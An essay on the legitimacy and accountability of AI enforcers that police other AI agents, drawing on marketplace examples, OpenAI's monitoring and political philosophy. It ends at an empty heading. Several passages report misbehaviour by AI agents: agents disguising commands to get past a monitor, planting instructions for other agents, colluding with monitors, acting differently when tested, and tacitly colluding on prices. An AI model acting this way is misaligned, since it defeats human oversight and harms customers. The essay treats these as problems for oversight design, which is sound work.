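# Legitimacy and accountability of AI systems that enforce rules on other AI systems

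## AI systems that police other AI systems, and the terms used to judge them

An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects rule violations by other AI systems, judges them, or imposes sanctions for them. The systems it checks, called policed agents, are AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats, with some independence from the people it works for. Companies now use agents to write code, process claims, answer customers and bargain with suppliers. The deployer is the person or organisation a policed agent acts for, and the operator is the organisation that runs the enforcer and sets its powers. The operator and deployer may be the same company, as when a firm monitors its own coding agents, or unrelated parties with opposed interests.

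Operators turn to enforcers mainly because people cannot keep up. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that over 1.6 million agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but they had only about 17,000 human owners, or more than ninety agents per owner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene, and that oversight designed for human pace gets overloaded. They conclude that oversight has to shift toward guardrails and controls that scale. This is a good argument for automating the checks, but a badly run enforcer also works faster than a human can intervene, and the argument leaves open who gave the enforcer its power and who would find out if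 it misused that power.

### A marketplace and its enforcer

Reid and colleagues describe marketplaces in which one platform sets the rules and the agents of many firms compete under them. In a hypothetical marketplace of this kind, there are a million agent sessions a month, where a session is one agent's unbroken stretch of work for one deployer. The operator runs an enforcer that can warn an agent, suspend it temporarily or remove it permanently. A million sessions a month is about 23 a minute. If a human reviewer needed five minutes for each, the operator would need about 520 full-time reviewers to read them all. An AI system therefore reads the sessions, and people see what it passes on to them.

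Enforcement there has five stages: a rule, detection, judgement, sanction and review. Reid and colleagues use price collusion as an example to show what happens at each stage.

The rule comes from the operator, whose terms forbid sellers and their agents from colluding on prices. A rule has to reach the people it binds in a form they can apply, which is harder than it seems. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires AI agents to identify themselves as automated systems, comply with a new Agent Policy at all times, and cease access if Amazon requests it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*, the update added Amazon's existing stance against covert agent access to its marketplace to seller contracts. In replies to the announcement, one seller pointed out that the link to the Agent Policy led to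 the wrong page, and another asked whether "automated software" included ordinary programs that fetch a shop's pending orders and send back tracking numbers.

The monitor is the part of the enforcer responsible for detection. It reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspected violations. In the collusion example, no firm tells its agent to collude. Each agent observes that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level without any messages between sellers. A monitor that read only messages would miss this. One that reads the agents' reasoning may find the logic stated there. If not, a monitor that compares prices across all the sellers can detect the matching rises.

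A flag only raises a suspicion of collusion, because prices also rise together when a wholesale cost goes up. At the judgement stage, a person or system must decide whether the facts amount to collusion and how serious it is. Reid and colleagues sketch a version in which an automatic circuit breaker suspends the matching agents once the pattern appears, which combines detection, judgement and sanction in a single step. Acting this quickly limits how long customers overpay, but nobody checks for an innocent explanation, such as a higher wholesale cost, until after the agents are suspended.

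A sanction is any penalty the enforcer imposes on an agent, from a warning to permanent removal. Most of the harm falls on the deployer, since a suspended sales agent makes no sales. In review, someone re-examines the decision, at the deployer's request or on the operator's own initiative, and can reverse it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to AI. If the system that hears the appeal has the same flaw as the system that made the decision, it will tend to confirm the error.

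### Two working cases

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. In the spring of 2026 its monitoring covered 99.9 per cent of that traffic, and the remainder came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. The main monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its calls to software tools and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same records. The AI systems detected problems and made a first estimate of their severity, and the more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The main monitor has caught agents disguising their commands to get past it. Hardly anyone would dispute OpenAI's authority to monitor these agents, because it runs them, employs their users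 and sets the rules.

Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that in early 2026 Google cut off access to its AI platform Antigravity for numerous users of OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents on one's own computer. Developers had used an OpenClaw plugin to log in through Antigravity and use Google's Gemini models at a subsidised rate. Google said that this broke its terms of service and that the extra load had degraded the service. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that, according to a Google DeepMind spokesperson, the company did not mean to ban third-party use permanently, only to bring it into line with the terms. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that the program would drop support for Google.

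Whether software, staff or both applied these suspensions, they fell on the deployer's account, so a developer whose agent had broken the terms lost Antigravity even for permitted work. The company that wrote the rule also bore the cost of the violations and decided the penalty. These facts don't make the suspensions wrong, but whether they were right depends on more than whether the developers had used the plugin.

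### Legitimacy, fair procedure and accountability

Legitimacy is the enforcer's right to exercise its power. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of those affected that an authority is entitled to their obedience. Philosophers argue about the right, while psychologists and criminologists measure the belief, usually with surveys. Because people can believe in an authority that has no right to rule or resent one that does, a survey of deployers cannot establish that an operator was entitled to suspend them.

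An enforcer can be accurate and still be illegitimate. Suppose a large seller in a marketplace, without asking the operator or anyone else, builds an AI system that finds colluding agents and jams their connections to the market. Even if every agent it shuts out had colluded, the system is illegitimate because nobody gave the seller the power to shut out its competitors.

Much of the research on perceived legitimacy concerns procedural justice, which is fairness in how an authority makes decisions and treats people. The American psychologist Tom Tyler did a good deal of this work, on courts and police. Researchers commonly distinguish four elements: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Voice is the chance to give one's side before a decision is made. For example, a seller could explain the wholesale cost before being suspended. Neutrality means that the same facts lead to the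 same result for every deployer, including when the operator has its own sales agents in the market. Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights, and in the marketplace it mostly concerns the human at the deploying firm who has to handle the notice.

Trustworthy motives are probably the hardest of the four elements to demonstrate. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Google's side of the Antigravity dispute cited limited capacity and a wish "to be fair to our actual users". A developer who had just lost access could as easily conclude that Google was protecting its subsidy, and both explanations may be true. Even all four elements together don't guarantee a correct decision. An enforcer could hear the seller out, apply the rule evenly, write politely and mean well, and still mistake a rise in costs for collusion.

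The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An operator that publishes monthly suspension figures is not accountable in this sense if no one can question the figures or act on them, because it then has no forum.

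Accountability also depends on which forum the enforcer answers to. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, uses the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics disagree about its accountability because each side has a different relationship in mind. The same could happen in the marketplace if the enforcement team reports to the operator's board every month but a removed deployer has nobody to ask.

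Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can be the actor. Lechterman reports the view of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist, that an AI system can be accountable without being blameworthy, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Reid and colleagues deny that an AI is sanctionable or answerable for its actions, and want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Bovens's definition supports Reid and colleagues. Deletion is a consequence of a sort, but a duty to explain requires someone who can owe an explanation. An enforcer can generate text explaining why it removed a seller, which may be useful evidence, but it cannot restore the lost trade or change the policy, as the operator can. For an enforcer, the actor in Bovens's relationship is therefore the operator.

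Trust in an enforcer does not make it accountable. Suppose the marketplace's enforcer has cut fraud, sends courteous notices and has the trust of nearly every deployer, but keeps no record of its reasons, and nobody outside the operator's enforcement team can question or overturn a removal. If it began to enforce the rules badly, deployers would probably go on trusting it for some time, because no one would be in a position to tell them.

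### Who guards the guards

A body with the power to check the enforcer could misuse that power too. The usual wording of this problem comes from the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth *Satire*: *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "who will guard the guards themselves?", though modern editors suspect that someone else inserted the lines. In the poem, friends advise a husband to lock up his wife under guard, and the speaker answers that she will plan ahead and seduce the guards first. Later writers applied the line to political power in general, and economists, including Leonid Hurwicz, have looked for arrangements that don't need an endless chain of guards.

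Juvenal's scene fits AI enforcers better than the general maxim does, because in the scene the guarded party corrupts the guard. A monitor reads text that the policed agent has produced, and that text can contain instructions. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook to plant instructions for other agents to follow, and an agent could try the same on a monitor. Even without such an attack, a monitor that is the same model as the policed agent, or a closely related one, may share a blind spot with the agent or judge it too leniently. OpenAI accepts that such collusion is a concern, and its use of several different monitors gives some protection against it.

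### How far the comparison with police goes

Police forces have long faced Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, and researchers have studied many of the attempts to answer it. Their findings are relevant to AI enforcers because the two jobs are similar. Far more people break minor rules than police could ever stop, so officers must choose whom to stop and whether a warning is enough. The same choices are built into an AI enforcer's settings, which determine what gets flagged and whether the result is a warning or a suspension. Both kinds of authority are coercive, since their sanctions take effect whether or not the target agrees. Both also work through many small encounters, of which supervisors see only a fraction.

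Police forces and the operators of AI enforcers also control much of the evidence about their own conduct. A police force writes the incident report and often holds the camera footage, and the operator holds the logs that show why the enforcer acted. Reid and colleagues describe how, when agents from different firms interact, each firm's records stay within that firm unless the firms have built a way to join them. A suspended seller may therefore be unable to reconstruct the case without help from the operator it is complaining about.

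AI enforcers also differ from human ones in that an operator can copy them, so thousands of identical instances may be at work at once. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can repeat across every instance of an agent, which has no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees. The same warning applies to enforcers. If the marketplace's enforcer mistakes a shared rise in costs for collusion, it may do so in every product category on the same day, and no colleague will have exposed the mistake by handling a similar case differently. Copying also makes repair easier, because an operator can replace every copy of a model in one update, while retraining a police force takes years.

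Operators can also test an enforcer on staged cases. The marketplace operator could invent one seller that colludes and another that merely passes on a higher cost, present each a thousand times, and then change only the deployer's name to see whether the verdict shifts. A police chief could not run this test on an officer. However, a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test. Reid and colleagues list evaluations that check for this by telling a system in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that it is not being monitored.

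The remaining difference is in who is being policed. A person stopped by the police has liberty, income and dignity at stake, but whether any AI system has interests of its own is unsettled. Agent identities are also transient, and Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. Platforms hold humans responsible instead. Digital Today reported in March 2026 that Moltbook, shortly after Meta bought it, revised its terms to deny agents legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

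Evidence from policing therefore carries over unevenly. Findings about institutions, such as how a force behaves when it investigates itself, apply fairly directly to operators, because they are also organisations of people. Findings about how people respond to fair treatment may hold for deployers, with some caution, since a firm protecting its revenue is in a different position from a driver at a traffic stop. These findings are at most a source of hypotheses to test on the agents themselves.

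## Deciding who may authorise an AI enforcer and to whom it must justify itself

An AI enforcer works the same way whether or not its operator has any right to use it. Operators usually base that right on owning the policed agents, on a contract the deployers have accepted, or on a power granted by public law. Each basis covers different people, so an enforcer that relies on one can easily act against someone that basis doesn't cover.

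### Ownership, contract and public law

OpenAI's authority to monitor its own coding agents comes from owning them. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a philosophical paper about automated decisions, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) assume that familiar powers of this kind need no new justification. For example, national laws already back an employer's power to hire and fire. On that assumption, an owner may stop its own agent for almost any reason.

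Ownership gives a company authority only over its own systems. If one of OpenAI's agents bargained with another firm's agent, OpenAI could restrain only its own. Owning a model also doesn't settle what the owner owes to outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If California is right, how a company polices its own models is partly the public's business.

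A contract extends the operator's authority further, to every deployer who accepts the terms. Amazon can tell a seller's agent to cease access because the seller agreed to that. But a contract doesn't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Suppose a purchasing agent from outside the marketplace offers a seller's agent a secret rebate through an open protocol that neither firm owns. The operator can suspend the seller's agent but can do nothing about the buyer's. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, which proposes registering agents, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) writes that private regimes can manage relations only between the parties to a transaction and the members of a particular regime, so dealings with third parties need a public regime. Better protocols won't remove this limit. According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that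 an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted.

Even those who did sign may not have given valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary, and a choice is voluntary only if the person had a reasonable alternative. There is none if a single provider controls the service, if every provider uses similar systems, or if the alternative is too impractical to use. A small seller that does nine-tenths of its trade in one marketplace would have to close if it refused the terms, while a multinational could sell elsewhere. The operator's claim to have consent is therefore weakest for the sellers that the operator can hurt most. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can still work where the stakes are low.

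The philosopher Seth Lazar sees a problem with relying on consent even where sellers have a choice. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, he argues that a user's consent to a capriciously run platform means something only if the user could have chosen a conscientiously run one. Conscientious governance is expensive, so the capricious platform's authority would depend on money its competitor spent. A seller that lets a monitor read its agent's conversations also exposes its customers' messages, though the customers have not agreed to this.

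Public law binds people without their individual agreement, so it can cover the purchasing agent from outside, but it applies a stricter test to who may use the power. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes the German version, in which any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute, and the official who acts must hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back to parliament. Private bodies may exercise delegated powers only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. These requirements don't mean that a legislature has to tune a monitor. Stone and Mittelstadt point to insurance, where the state sets capital requirements and bans discrimination, and insurers then set the premiums.

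Public law is limited because it stops at national borders, which many agents cross in a single task, and because private delegates tend to depart from the law they enforce. Lazar gives the example of online copyright, where governments made platforms immune from liability if they promptly removed pirated material. The platforms mostly wanted to limit their costs and legal exposure, so they predictably removed too much. In Lazar's view, they were rewriting copyright law without authorisation. The marketplace operator could likewise extend the law on collusion. Competition law in many countries forbids sellers to agree on prices but does not forbid them to watch a rival and follow its prices. An enforcer that suspends agents merely because their prices move together is applying a broader rule than the legislature made, and the operator can rely only on its contract to authorise the extra restriction.

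### Lazar's argument from power to publicity

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI concentrates this power, and his example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind it, could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Previously, nobody could have done that except through legislation or the courts.

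Lazar holds that such power, even when used for good ends, threatens the freedom of those under it and ranks some people above others. He therefore adds two requirements: procedural legitimacy, which concerns how the holder uses the power, and proper authority, which concerns whether this holder is entitled to use it. Legitimacy, in the sense of an enforcer's right to act, includes both. In his view, only an overwhelmingly important goal can excuse their absence.

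Procedural legitimacy involves limits on power before, during and after its use. Whoever holds power should have no more than its purpose requires. When using it, the holder should follow rules that people could know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let the accused see the evidence and reply. Afterwards, someone must be able to challenge the decision and eventually replace a holder who keeps failing. Proper authority comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democratic institutions. This makes the holder depend on those people, which restores some equality between them.

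From this Lazar derives what he calls the publicity requirement: those who authorise a power must be able to determine whether its holder is using it legitimately and with proper authority. Part of his reasoning is practical, since nobody can enforce limits without knowing whether the holder keeps to them. He also makes the stronger claim that publicity is part of what legitimacy is, because you do not have an equal relationship with an authority if you cannot tell whether it treats you as an equal. Authorisation also works like consent. People have to know what they are authorising, third parties have to be able to see that the authorisation exists, and everyone has to know whether it is still in force, because otherwise nobody could withdraw it.

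Lazar imagines a town that deputises 1,000 special constables to penalise littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town did choose this constable, but the constable cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer authority. A policed agent that receives a stop order from an unfamiliar system is in the passer-by's position. It also has good reason to be suspicious, because many planted instructions circulate among agents on networks like Moltbook.

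Publicity requires the operator to be able to produce explanations on demand, often of the whole system rather than one case. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to judge from them whether the power is being used properly, but the operator need not explain every decision to every citizen. The explanations should cover which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a small or irrelevant change in the facts would have altered the result, and which people made the choices behind it. They should also include an audit trail showing who authorised whom, back to the public. Some details have to stay secret, since a seller who knew the exact threshold for collusion could price just beneath it. Lazar accepts this and would have the operator explain such details to the public's representatives in a secure setting.

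One could object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to measure accuracy, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. A marketplace operator can supply something like the trials by running staged cases and publishing the results, but it cannot offer a shared interest if it also competes with the sellers it polices. The operator therefore can't use the comparison with medicine to justify keeping its rules and test results secret, though the comparison may excuse its use of a model that nobody fully understands.

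Lazar's argument is about political communities, so a private firm might deny that it applies. He answers by distinguishing three kinds of power. Governments exercise power in the public's name, platforms that take over a governing job exercise it on the public's behalf, and most businesses exercise it merely by the public's leave. Procedural legitimacy applies to the second kind with much the same force as to the first, and may not apply to the third. An enforcer can exercise more than one kind. For example, it does a job that a competition authority would otherwise do when it polices price-fixing, but checking the size of product photographs is ordinary business. The operator therefore has to sort its rules by the kind of power they involve before it can know how much it must explain. This sorting is probably the hardest part of Lazar's view to apply, because a platform's private rules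 can determine who stays in business.

### When automation creates a new power

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that an institution that holds a power legitimately can still automate it illegitimately. They treat legitimacy as a relation between a particular decision-maker and the people subject to its decisions. If automation brings in a new decision-maker, or substantially changes what the existing one can do, it creates a new relation that must be legitimated separately. COMPAS did both, because it gave Northpointe an influence over detention that had belonged to the state and changed how judges decided, since they could now rely on scores whose basis was opaque.

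Suppose the marketplace's staff have long had an accepted power to suspend colluding sellers, and the operator buys an enforcer from an outside vendor. If the vendor's engineers decide how closely prices must match before the system acts, they are making policy for sellers who have never heard of them. The enforcer also expands the power itself, because the staff could read only a fraction of the marketplace's sessions and the enforcer reads them all. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that such "perfect enforcement" could punish the most minor infractions and leave no room to resist an unjust rule, or even to challenge it before a sanction takes effect. But fuller enforcement can also strengthen an authority's standing, Engel argues, because people who would willingly have kept a rule become less inclined to when many others get away with breaking it.

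The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI raises no new demand for legitimation where it works inside systems that are already coercive, or where it doesn't make coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the new relation needs justifying, regardless of the amount of coercion. This seems right about the vendor but is less clear for gradual changes. Every update to a model alters its decisions a little, and Stone and Mittelstadt don't say how much change makes a power new. An operator can address this by naming in advance the changes that require fresh authorisation, such as a new vendor or a new type of sanction.

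Stone and Mittelstadt also deny that skill gives someone the right to take control. Someone with an excellent investment record might manage a spendthrift friend's money far better than the friend does, but still has no right to take it over.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives performance a much larger role. *The Problem of Authority* restates and defends his "service conception", in which an authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. This has two conditions. The main one, the normal justification thesis, is that people would conform better to the reasons that apply to them by trying to follow the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement. The second is that acting on the right reasons matters more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Where both hold, the directive replaces the subject's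 own judgement of the case. Drivers, for example, need to keep to the same side of the road, and they do better by following the legislator's choice than by each working out which side is best.

The marketplace's collusion rule fits Raz's test well. Sellers already have legal and moral reasons not to fix prices, and an enforcer that compares prices across the whole market may spot a drift towards collusion that no single seller could see. The test compares two judgements on a particular question, so its result can change with the question. A seller knows its own wholesale costs better than the enforcer does, and has no reason to defer to the enforcer about whether those costs have risen. The test also concerns whose directives people should follow, and a right to suspend sellers needs a further argument.

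Critics say that Raz's account of authority leaves out the bond between rulers and ruled. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply that bond. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to command from superior knowledge.

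When the large seller builds its own enforcer and jams colluding rivals, Lazar can reject the enforcer simply because nobody authorised the seller. For Raz, its legitimacy depends on whether the rivals would do better by obeying it. They probably wouldn't, since the seller profits from shutting them out, but if the system were accurate and impartial, Raz would have a harder time explaining what was wrong. If a legislature properly authorised an enforcer that mistook cost rises for collusion half the time, the enforcer would fail Raz's test, because sellers would do better to trust their own judgement. Lazar would condemn its results too, but on his account of authority it would still have a right to act.

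The two views differ less over secrecy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that Raz requires subjects to be able to assess an authority's track record independently, but not to understand its reasoning. A marketplace that hides its wrongful suspensions therefore gives sellers no grounds to defer to it, even if there are few of them. For an enforcer that can ruin a business, Lazar's requirement of authorisation should come first, because we can't use performance to decide which of several competent bodies should hold the power. Raz's test, applied rule by rule, then gives a reason to take away powers that the enforcer exercises badly.

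Engel reports an experiment that bears on perceived legitimacy. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it as a tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most participants expected, correctly, that other voters would choose recipients they found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted the vote largely for its outcome rather than for the sake of having a say.

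### Who can demand a justification

Deployers have the most obvious claim to an explanation, because they lose business when the enforcer suspends their agents. They need to know the rules and who made them, in addition to their right to reasons in a particular case. Third parties also have a claim. In the marketplace, these include shoppers who overpay if the enforcer misses collusion, competitors who lose out if it favours another seller, and customers whose messages the monitor reads. An operator that explains itself only to suspended sellers will never hear from these people, because none of them will receive a suspension notice.

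Lazar thinks an AI enforcer must justify itself mainly to the political community. Even if a seller was correctly suspended and has no complaint, everyone else can object to a power that nobody authorised. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls governance that lacks justifications, identifiable authors and meaningful reconsideration "governance by no one". It is hard to decide which public counts when sellers, shoppers and the operator are in different countries. The sensible minimum is the public of each country where the enforcer's decisions take effect, acting through its regulators.

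The agents themselves would have a claim to justification if they had moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. An enforcer can be legitimate without anyone settling whether they do. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, without taking a view on their consciousness. Some scholars would give agents private-law rights, but Kolt notes that their arguments are ostensibly pragmatic, based on encouraging trade and protecting humans. Kolt also fears that agents could use such rights to shape the law to their own ends, as corporations have. Moral standing would not necessarily require that agents hold rights or consent to enforcement. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) points out that the law already protects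 animals by placing duties on humans, and an operator could similarly have to justify its treatment of agents to a human trustee. In the meantime, storing a removed agent's records and settings rather than deleting them is an inexpensive precaution that also helps if the removal was a mistake.

### Putting the authority in writing

An operator should therefore publish a written mandate stating what it has authorised the enforcer to do before switching it on, so that people can compare the enforcer's conduct with the mandate. The mandate should name the source of authority for each rule and the person who approved it. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) similarly say in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that humans must define and record agents' objectives so that responsibility stays traceable to people.

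The scope should be narrow enough for an outsider to tell when the enforcer has exceeded it. In the marketplace, it might cover registered agents while they trade there, under a published list of rules. It would exclude their work on other platforms. It would also exclude the purchasing agent with the secret rebate, which the operator could report to a regulator but not punish. The powers should be equally specific. For example, the enforcer might warn an agent or suspend it for up to a day, and refer longer suspensions to a person. Every order should carry a credential that the agent and its deployer can check against the public mandate.

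Prohibited acts should be listed separately, because a capable system may find ways to catch violators that no one thought to rule out. The monitor should not change its own thresholds, apply unpublished rules, interfere with systems outside the marketplace or act against deployers for complaining. Kolt worries that companies will direct enforcement to suit their business interests, so the list should also bind the operator and forbid it from using what the monitor reads to improve its own sales.

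The mandate should expire after a fixed period, such as six months, unless somebody renews it. The operator then has to make the case for the enforcer again in light of its record, and a forgotten authorisation can't continue indefinitely. The mandate should lapse sooner if the operator changes the vendor or adds a sanction, for the reasons Stone and Mittelstadt give.

Finally, the mandate should assign rule-making, detection and judgement to different parties. A body that does all three can change a rule to fit whatever it has detected and then judge that it was right. Kolt raises the related danger that AI agents will write or enforce rules that apply to themselves. This has begun in a mild form. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that guides the model's behaviour, lists several Claude models among its authors, and in many cases they supplied the first drafts. For an enforcer,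 people should make the rules, the monitor should only flag possible violations, and a different system or a person should judge them. Two copies of one model should not count as different systems, because they share blind spots.

Separation takes time, so an automatic circuit breaker is a reasonable exception if it can impose only a short hold that ends unless a separate judge confirms it. Separation inside one company is also weaker than it looks, because the rule-writers and the judges may answer to the same chief executive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would have the four actors in society check one another. In the marketplace, that suggests at least one judge whom the operator can't dismiss. But Almeida and colleagues warn against adding layers of algorithmic controllers until humans are shut out, and insist that people lead the auditing.

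### Legal proposals for governing agents

Recent legal proposals mostly start with the agent being policed rather than the enforcer. Hadfield wants agents that operate in markets to have public, durable and traceable identification, as corporations do. She notes that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. Anyone dealing with an agent would have a legal duty to check its registration, so revoking the registration would quickly end the agent's economic usefulness and act as an "off-switch". Blycha and colleagues describe a more detailed mechanism, in which a registry ties each AI system to an identified legal person and software checks each act against contracts and current law while the agent is working.

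Registration would help where no contract applies. The marketplace operator could find out which firm is behind the purchasing agent and take the matter to that firm or to a court. But whoever can revoke registrations is also an enforcer, with a harsher sanction than any single marketplace has, because a seller suspended from one marketplace can still trade on others. The registry would need its own mandate, covering who may revoke a registration, on what evidence and for how long. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance as an open question.

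O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. They would also require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, particularly in government, where immunity often shields officials and the state from liability. An enforcer built this way would refuse an operator's order to suspend a rival in breach of competition law. It might still obey a lawful order that fell outside its mandate, so the operator would also have to build the mandate's limits into the design.

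Hadfield's other proposal, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest to authorising the enforcer itself. In a "regulatory market", a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to work out the detailed requirements, and each AI company chooses one of these firms as its regulator. Hadfield means this to correct a democratic deficit, in which industry decides how much risk is acceptable. A government could similarly set a ceiling on wrongful suspensions, license enforcement firms to work within it, and require marketplaces to hire one. The enforcer would then have public authority and some independence from the marketplace operator. But the operator could still choose the most lenient firm, so the arrangement would depend on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

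## Detecting violations and setting the rate of false alarms

Even a properly authorised enforcer will miss some violations and flag some agents that did nothing wrong. Its operator sets a threshold for how suspicious a session must look before it is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations, and lowering it does the opposite. Choosing the threshold is partly a technical matter, but it also determines who is harmed by the mistakes.

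### Why most flags can be wrong

Recall is the share of violating sessions that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are violating. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the marketplace's million monthly sessions break a rule, which makes 5,000 violating sessions and 995,000 compliant ones. A monitor with 98 per cent recall flags 4,900 of the violating sessions. If its false positive rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 49,750 compliant sessions. Only 4,900 of its 54,650 flags are correct, so its precision is about 9 per cent.

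The precision is this low because of the base rate, the share of all sessions that contain a violation. Compliant sessions outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than a high success rate among the violators. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds that a flag is right = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (violating sessions ÷ compliant sessions)

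Here the first bracket is 19.6 and the second is 1/199, so the odds are about one to ten. Perfect recall would still give a precision of only about 9 per cent, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 16 per cent.

Suppose the operator raises the threshold, so that recall falls to 60 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent. Both settings are illustrative. The last row uses the earlier assumption of five minutes of review per session.

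| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Violations flagged | 4,900 | 3,000 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Compliant sessions flagged | 49,750 | 995 |
| Precision | 9% | 75% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 28 | about 2 |

Precision also changes with the share of sessions that break a rule, even if the monitor stays the same. If 5 per cent of sessions broke a rule, the low threshold would give a precision of 51 per cent. If the enforcer deterred half the current violations, precision would fall below 5 per cent, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse.

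### What each threshold costs, and whom

At the low threshold, deployers and reviewers bear most of the burden. An enforcer that suspended an agent on every flag would act against about ten compliant sessions for each violation. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and this setting nearly reverses that ratio.

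False alarms also accumulate. A compliant seller whose agent runs 100 sessions a month can expect five false flags every month. If the marketplace removed any agent with three flags, it would remove nearly nine in ten such sellers' agents within the first month. At the high threshold, the same seller has about a 10 per cent chance of receiving a false flag in a given month. These figures assume that false alarms fall at random. They probably fall repeatedly on sellers whose wholesale costs swing sharply, and a seller with steady costs may never be flagged.

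The high threshold shifts the harm to shoppers who overpay and to honest competitors, because 2,000 violations a month go unflagged. These people rarely know they have lost anything, while suspended deployers know and complain, so an operator guided by complaints will tend to raise the threshold. Legal liability can lead operators to lower it instead. The platforms in Lazar's copyright example removed too much because the law made them liable only for what they left up.

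An operator can make the trade-off explicit by putting figures on the harms. Let C be the harm of suspending a compliant agent and H the harm prevented by suspending a real violator. Suspension does more good than harm only if the probability of a violation exceeds C ÷ (C + H). If a wrongful suspension costs a seller $1,000 and a violation costs shoppers $3,000, the probability must exceed 25 per cent. The probability for the average flag is well below 25 per cent at the low threshold and well above it at the high threshold. Flags that only just cross either threshold are weaker evidence than the average flag. Asking the seller for an explanation does much less harm than suspending it, so a weaker suspicion can justify asking.

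The marketplace could therefore use both thresholds, with the lower one triggering a closer look and the higher one a short hold. But the sum of harms doesn't show that a compliant seller should have to lose $1,000 for the shoppers' benefit, and an operator that accepts such losses to enforce its rules has a good reason to compensate sellers for them. The people who approve the enforcer's mandate should also approve its false positive rate. The operator can publish that rate while keeping the threshold secret.

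### How well current monitors detect misconduct

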